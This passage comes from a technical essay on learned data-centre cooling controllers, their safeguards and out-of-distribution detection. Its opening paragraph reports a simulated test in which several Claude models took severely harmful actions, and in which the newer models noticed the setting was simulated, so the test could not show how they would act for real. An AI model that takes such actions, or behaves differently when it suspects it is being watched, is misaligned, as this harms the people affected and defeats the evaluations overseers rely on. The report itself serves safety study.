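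In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models always stated first, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so this kind of test cannot establish whether they would stop if the same surroundings were real.

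## Reinforcement learning in data-centre cooling

Learned cooling controllers like the one used as an example so far exist, and a few have run the cooling in production data centres. In a typical large data centre, chillers and cooling towers make cold water, which pumps send to air-cooling units in the server rooms. Fans in these units blow air past the cold water and into the aisles, where the servers draw it in. The water returns warm, and the chillers and towers release its heat outdoors. Cooling uses about 30% to 40% of a typical data centre's energy, according to *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025).

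A controller sets how hard each piece of equipment works, often by choosing setpoints, which are target values for simpler local controllers. These choices interact, because running the cooling towers harder uses more power there but can save more in the chillers. The best balance depends on the weather and the load, so a learned controller may improve on fixed rules.

A cooling controller wastes electricity if it cools too much and lets servers overheat if it cools too little. In *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) asked 77 operators who had suffered a significant outage in the past three years what the worst one cost. About 52% said between $100,000 and $1 million, and 19% said more. These figures show why an operator might turn down an energy saving that carries a small risk of overheating, though they do not give the cost of a bad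 cooling decision, because power problems were the most common cause of outages.

### Google's autonomous system

In 2016, Google used software to recommend cooling settings, which its operators applied by hand. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) described a successor that controlled the cooling directly in several Google data centres. Every five minutes, it took readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted the effects of different combinations of actions. The system then chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use among those that met its safety constraints.

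Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards:

- The system estimated its confidence in each possible action and discarded those with low confidence.
- It checked the chosen actions against limits set by the operators, and the local control system checked them again against its own limits.
- It monitored the plant continuously for breaches of the safety constraints.
- After a breach, it switched automatically to a neutral state.
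- It made these transfers smoothly, to avoid sudden changes in the plant.
- The cloud software and the plant stayed in constant communication.
- Conventional rules stood ready to take over.
- Operators could override the system at any time.

Only the first safeguard concerns unfamiliar situations. Gamble and Gao do not report how the system calculated its confidence, how many actions it discarded, or whether any of those actions would have caused problems.

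The system used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than the historical baseline at launch, and around 30% less after nine months. Google kept it within a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings in return for safety. The narrow range probably also reduced the need for a detector, because a controller that stays close to normal operation is less likely to push the plant into unfamiliar states.

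*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's cooling controller as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it may have used predictive control, which plans with a model of the cooling system. Engineers from Google and DeepMind described their own reinforcement learning algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. The distinction matters little for out-of-distribution detection, because both kinds of controller can fail when their predictions are wrong.

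### AI cooling in 2026

AI is increasingly common in data-centre cooling, but there is little public evidence about how well it works. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) describes reports of double-digit savings, which are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site would save. Donnellan and colleagues found that few organisations have experience with AI designed for data centres, and that those that do are reluctant to publish results that might help competitors.

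In their survey, only 31% of operators, down from 35% in 2025, said they would let an adequately trained AI system control equipment, for example by choosing cooling setpoints within fixed ranges. But 71% would let it analyse sensor data or prioritise alarms. These answers measure willingness rather than use, but they suggest that operators would accept a learned detector more readily than a learned controller.

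Most research has stayed in simulation. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, classified 28 studies of control methods, including some that schedule computing work instead of cooling. Eighteen used only simulation, and five used physical hardware or a production site. These counts are approximate because the researchers classified the papers from their abstracts. Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* reports a joint trial, due to start in July 2026, that will predict servers' thermal state and adjust the cooling to match.

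### How BCOOLER filters actions

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed account of a related system. The algorithm, BCOOLER, controlled the chiller plants of a university and of a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. These plants were harder to control than Google's because demand changed with the number of people present and the agent had to coordinate several chillers.

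BCOOLER uses an ensemble of ten neural networks. Each takes 50 measurements and 12 proposed settings, and predicts energy use and 24 constrained sensor readings over the next 15 minutes. Every five minutes, BCOOLER generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy fixed limits on the settings themselves. It then discards any combination for which the predictions come too close to a limit on a future reading. For an upper limit $u$, an action $a$ in state $s$ survives only if

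$$\mu(s,a)+\alpha\,\sigma(s,a)\le u,$$

where μ is the mean of the ten predictions, σ is their standard deviation, and α sets the degree of caution. Luo and colleagues used α = 1. The table applies the rule to three invented actions with a temperature limit of 27 °C.

| Action | Mean prediction | Spread | Mean plus spread | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| A | 26.5 | 0.8 | 27.3 | Rejected |
| B | 25.8 | 0.3 | 26.1 | Kept |
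| C | 23.0 | 2.5 | 25.5 | Kept |

All three mean predictions are below the limit. BCOOLER rejects A only because the networks disagree about it, but keeps C, on which they disagree three times as much, because C's mean is so far below the limit. The filter therefore measures the risk of crossing a limit, and ensemble disagreement is only one part of that risk. According to Gamble and Gao, Google's system discarded low-confidence actions altogether.

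The margin is also small. Even if prediction errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation equal to the spread, an action exactly on the boundary would exceed the limit 16% of the time. Disagreement among the ten networks doesn't measure random variation in the plant, which they may all predict equally badly.

Among the actions that pass the constraint filter, BCOOLER usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use after adding the spread of the predictions as a penalty. On 5% of steps, or about 14 times a day at one decision every five minutes, it explores instead. It then chooses at random, giving more weight to actions with lower predicted energy use and a wider spread of predictions. The same measure of unfamiliarity can therefore serve as a warning or as a reason to try an action.

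#### Results and handing back control

Luo and colleagues tested BCOOLER for three months at each site, alternating daily with the existing rule-based controller. They discarded the first two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and loads. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. They show results on sensor limits for one experiment, in which BCOOLER stayed within the limits about as often as the rule-based controller did.

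Control returned to the rules if BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or found no acceptable action. Either company could also switch it off, and an operator had to turn it back on by hand. In principle, an empty list of actions could signal a very unfamiliar state, which might make every prediction too uncertain to pass. In the cases that Luo and colleagues describe, however, the list was empty because the constraints contradicted each other.

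### When every network ignores the actions

BCOOLER's filter depends on the networks' predictions differing where they lack data. Before the live tests, the engineers had less than a year of records from the rule-based controller, which always responded to the same conditions in the same way, and many settings never changed. The networks could therefore predict the readings well from the state of the plant alone, and their predictions often did not depend on the actions at all.

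Suppose a rule has always run the fans at 60%, and the room has stayed near 25 °C. Ten networks trained on these records all predict about 25.3 °C at any fan speed, with a spread of 0.1 °C. The controller scores a fan speed of 20% by adding the spread to the prediction. The result is 25.4 °C, well below the limit of 27 °C, and this speed uses the least energy, so the controller picks it and the room overheats.

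Luo and colleagues do not report the spread of predictions for their faulty models. But if none of the networks' predictions depend on an action, changing that action does not change the spread. The CoinRun agent's training had a similar gap.

#### Testing the response to each action

Ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal the fault, because the test records contained the same unchanging settings. Luo and colleagues took a recorded state, changed one setting while holding everything else fixed, and compared the change in the prediction with what engineers would expect. In one test, they raised and lowered a chiller's temperature setpoint by half a degree Fahrenheit and checked the predicted change in energy use.

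The engineers based the changes they expected on expert knowledge and the plant's records. For example, two chillers used more energy than one at a load of about 700 kilowatts, but less at about 2,800 kilowatts. Early models did not respond at all when the engineers changed the number of chillers.

The engineers collected a few dozen such relationships and combined the errors into one score:

$$\text{test score}=\operatorname{average}\left(\frac{|\text{predicted change}-\text{expected change}|}{\text{scale of that relationship}}\right).$$

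If an extra pump should add 20 kilowatts and a model predicts 2, the error of 18 is divided by a scale of 10, so the test adds 1.8 to the model's score. A model that predicts no increase gets 2. This score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

The engineers reduced the 176 available measurements to 50 and gave different groups of predictions their own inputs so that the networks would use the actions. They sometimes accepted a larger prediction error to get a better response to actions. The networks still did not capture some relationships, including the effect of the number of condenser water pumps. The engineers then trained them only on data that BCOOLER had generated, which contained more varied actions than the rule-based controller's data but was only about a tenth the size.

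The tests were too short to measure how much each remedy helped. Sensitivity tests catch only the errors someone thought to check for. They examine a model before deployment, so they complement a detector, which has to respond to the plant as it runs.

### What changes in a working plant

Luo and colleagues also describe how the plants themselves changed. The table classifies the changes as observation faults or dynamics changes.

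| Change | Speed | Type |
|---|---|---|
| A temperature sensor drifts | Gradual | Observation fault |
| A technician recalibrates it | Sudden | Observation fault |
| Scale, dirt or corrosion builds up in a heat exchanger | Months to years | Dynamics change |
| Someone cleans the heat exchanger | Sudden | Dynamics change |
| Engineers update the software that turns the agent's actions into commands | Sudden | Dynamics change |

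The sudden changes all come from maintenance or improvements. If a controller was trained on data from a faulty sensor, correct readings can fall outside its training distribution, so a detector may raise an alarm just after a repair. The software changed several times during the live tests.

BCOOLER learned to compensate for a bad sensor. The supply water had an upper limit of 45 °F (7.2 °C), and a sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the main supply sensor. When the chiller was set to 45 °F, the main sensor therefore measured 43 °F. BCOOLER saved energy by setting the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the supply to exactly 45 °F.

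If a technician then recalibrated the chiller's sensor to match the main one, the same request would deliver water at 47 °F, above the limit. BCOOLER retrains every day, but a month of records contains about 10,000 examples and a day adds only about 300, so the old relationship could still influence its predictions for some time. A correction that works well in familiar conditions can therefore cause a violation after a repair, although Luo and colleagues do not describe such an incident.

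The ensemble might miss a change like this because the spread of its predictions does not depend on the observed outcome. When a heat exchanger gradually clogs, the same settings in the same state cool less than before, but the networks' predictions may stay close together. A detector such as PEDM would provide more direct evidence of the change because it compares each prediction with the outcome. Daily retraining helps a controller adapt but does not alert operators to the change.

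#### Checks on sensor data

In the records and live data, Luo and colleagues found missing values, physically impossible readings, sudden jumps, sensors stuck at one value, and measurements in different units from the limits. Simple checks in their software automatically detected many of the problems in the live data. When a sensor had a short gap, the software filled in an earlier reading.

The team noticed other problems only by watching BCOOLER's performance closely, or because the plant had switched it off. The switch-off rules did not measure how familiar the inputs were, but they still alerted people to bad data. Luo and colleagues do not report how many problems these checks caught, missed or wrongly flagged, so we cannot compare the checks with a learned detector.

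### An explicit uncertainty threshold

*A Safe and Data-efficient Model-based Reinforcement Learning System for HVAC Control* (Ding, An and colleagues, 2024) came closer to explicit out-of-distribution detection. It describes CLUE, a system that controls heating and cooling in buildings. CLUE predicts the next state with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions are less certain when it has few similar examples.

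CLUE plans many sequences of actions and discards those whose first action is too uncertain, even if the predicted temperature is comfortable. It would reject an action like C in the earlier table if the spread was above its threshold. If no sequence remains, a default controller takes over. Ding and colleagues choose the threshold by testing how well uncertainty predicts the model's errors on historical data.

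In simulations of a small office building in three cities, CLUE needed seven days of data from the building because its model had already learned from other buildings' data. An earlier system based on an ensemble had needed 183 days. Comfort violations were 12% lower on average than with other methods that learned a model of the building. These results support using uncertainty to choose actions, but they come from simulation, and an overheated server room is a much bigger problem than an uncomfortable office. CLUE also calculates its uncertainty before the outcome is known, so, like BCOOLER, it can miss a clogged heat exchanger.

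### Learning from records in a production data centre

Zhan and colleagues used offline reinforcement learning to control the cooling in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China that hosts a video-sharing website. This method trains a policy entirely on existing records, without letting it experiment on the equipment. The policy set the fan speeds and water valves of the air-cooling units.

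The records covered 20 months in one room and 15 in the other, but the conventional controllers that produced them had tried a narrow range of actions. BCOOLER dealt with this problem by exploring. Zhan and colleagues instead train the policy to stay near the recorded actions. In simplified form, training maximises the average over the records of

$$\lambda Q(s,\pi(s))-\lVert\pi(s)-a\rVert^2-\ell_{\text{sym}}(s,\pi(s)).$$

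The first term rewards actions with a high estimated value, which reflects energy use and temperature. The second penalises distance between the policy's action π(s) and the recorded action $a$. If the recorded fan speed is 60%, the penalty is 0.01 for proposing 70% and 0.09 for proposing 90%. The weight λ balances the two terms, and moderately increasing λ improved energy savings.

The last term is a time-symmetry constraint. One model, $f$, predicts how a compressed description of the room, $z$, will change over the next step. A second model, $g$, starts from the predicted later state and predicts the change backwards in time. The two changes should cancel:

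$$\ell_{\text{sym}}=\lVert f(z,a)+g(z+f(z,a),a)\rVert^2.$$

If $f$ predicts a rise of 0.4 and $g$ predicts a fall of 0.4 for the reverse step, the penalty is zero. If $g$ predicts a fall of only 0.1, the penalty is 0.09. The constraint requires the two models to agree about the same step, which discourages the policy from choosing actions for which their predictions are inconsistent. It doesn't require the physical process to be reversible, so it can be used even though heat doesn't flow back into the servers when the fans slow down.

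#### Results over 2,000 hours

The data centre's operator first let the policy control four units in each room, then six, then all 10 or 11. Over 2,000 hours in 2024, the air-cooling units' energy use fell by 14% to 21% relative to that of the servers. The figure excludes the chillers and towers, although short comparisons before and after the policy took over showed no noticeable effect on the water system.

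In one room, the cooling units' average power fell from about 37 to 30 kilowatts. At an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, this saves about $6,000 a year. A $100,000 outage would cancel about 16 years of those savings, so a controller has to be very reliable to be worth using.

Zhan and colleagues observed no safety violations in 2,000 hours. This is stronger evidence than a simulation would provide, but if violations occurred at random, it would still be compatible with about one every four weeks. The conventional controller also kept the cold aisles below the 25 °C limit in a 14-day comparison, so the absence of violations does not show that the new policy was safer.

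The researchers made riskier comparisons in a small test room with 22 servers, where they lowered the temperature limit to 22 °C and ran each method for six hours at three levels of server load. Two other reinforcement learning methods used little energy but controlled temperature poorly, while the new method had no violations. Removing the time-symmetry constraint made the new method less energy-efficient.

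#### Restraint without an alarm

The penalties apply only during training. After deployment, the policy turns each set of readings into fan speeds and valve openings, and Zhan and colleagues do not describe any score that would make it abstain or hand over control. If the recalibrated thermometer suddenly reads two degrees higher, the policy responds to that reading as it would to any other.

Their system filters out problematic sensor data and averages each action with the previous four. Averaging prevents sudden changes, but a new action then takes 20 minutes to have its full effect, which could be too slow in an emergency. The researchers propose retraining every few months on new records, which would help with slow changes but not with a fault that develops in an hour.

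In one test, the load on a rack of servers dropped sharply and rose again. A unit under the new policy adjusted promptly, while a conventionally controlled unit left its fan speed unchanged. This is good evidence that the policy can handle changing loads, but not that it can detect a load unlike any in its records.

The system already has a forward model that predicts how the room will change. An operator could use it to raise an alarm when the next readings differ unusually far from its predictions. The detector ACTI also began with both kinds of model but needed only the forward one.

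### Checking actions in a digital twin

A controller can also test an action in a simulation before applying it. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, use a digital twin, a virtual copy of the plant updated with incoming sensor data. Several learned policies propose actions, and the twin predicts each action's result. If an action would break a limit, the system replaces it with the nearest safe action. The system then selects the best candidate, and an engineer can approve it, change it or choose a more conservative strategy.

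Zhang and colleagues built a digital twin (a simulation) of a real data centre and calibrated it until its average errors on six measurements were between 0.5% and 2.9%. In the twin, learned policies used up to 4.09% less energy than conventional rules while keeping the air entering the servers between 18 and 27 °C. The result shows that the method works if the twin is accurate, and the researchers call for wider tests in real data centres.

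Changes that affect a learned controller can also make the digital twin's predictions wrong. Suppose the twin models the heat exchanger as clean and predicts that an action will bring the air to 26 °C. If the exchanger is clogged, the air would actually reach 27.8 °C, but the action would still pass the check. The 1.8-degree error would appear only in the sensor readings after the action.

That difference could trigger an alarm, but the method uses such differences to recalibrate the twin. Recalibration keeps the twin accurate as equipment ages, but it could also hide a drifting sensor by fitting the twin to false readings. Zhang and colleagues leave to future work methods that account for the twin's uncertainty.

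#### Running a controller without giving it control

*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, recommends a "shadow mode" between simulation and deployment. The learned controller receives live data and records what it would have done, while the existing controller runs the plant. Operators can compare the two without risk before giving the learned controller limited control over less critical equipment.

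Shadow mode would also be useful for testing a detector, because operators could count its false alarms on real data before connecting it to anything. But shadow mode cannot show what the new controller's actions would have caused. A policy that would slowly overheat the room may look reasonable at every step, because the old controller keeps returning the room to a familiar state.

### Detectors and engineering limits

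Only a few of these safeguards measure unfamiliarity.

| Safeguard | What it responds to | Is it OOD detection? |
|---|---|---|
| Discarding low-confidence actions (Google, CLUE) | Uncertainty about a proposed action | Yes, for actions |
| Mean plus spread within a limit (BCOOLER) | Uncertainty and closeness to a limit | Partly |
| Staying near recorded actions (Zhan and colleagues) | Distance from the records during training | No, it restrains the policy without an alarm |
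| Checks for missing, stuck or impossible readings | Known kinds of bad data | Only in a narrow sense, through fixed rules |
| Temperature limits and two-layer checks | A value outside an allowed range | No |
| Digital-twin check | A predicted breach of a limit | No |
| Failover, backup rules and human override | A breach, a fault or an operator's decision | No, these are responses |

Unlike detectors, engineering limits respond to danger whether or not the situation is familiar, but they depend on the sensors. If a thermometer reads two degrees too low, a room at 28 °C appears to be at 26 °C and does not trigger a 27 °C limit. A second check that uses the same thermometer adds no protection. A detector could flag that the reading no longer fits the other sensors' readings or the recent actions, even before any value crosses a limit.

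The evidence from real plants favours the simpler safeguards. Luo and colleagues report that automatic data checks found real sensor problems and that some switch-offs led them to other sensor problems. Neither they nor Gamble and Gao describe an uncertainty score detecting a real unfamiliar state, and CLUE's results come from simulation. The uncertainty filters may have prevented accidents, but these can't be counted because the discarded actions were never taken.

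Maintenance records would allow a more direct test. They show when technicians recalibrated sensors or cleaned heat exchangers, so an operator could run a detector on stored data from before and after each date, using periods with similar weather and server load. The test would show whether the detector flags real changes and how often it raises false alarms.
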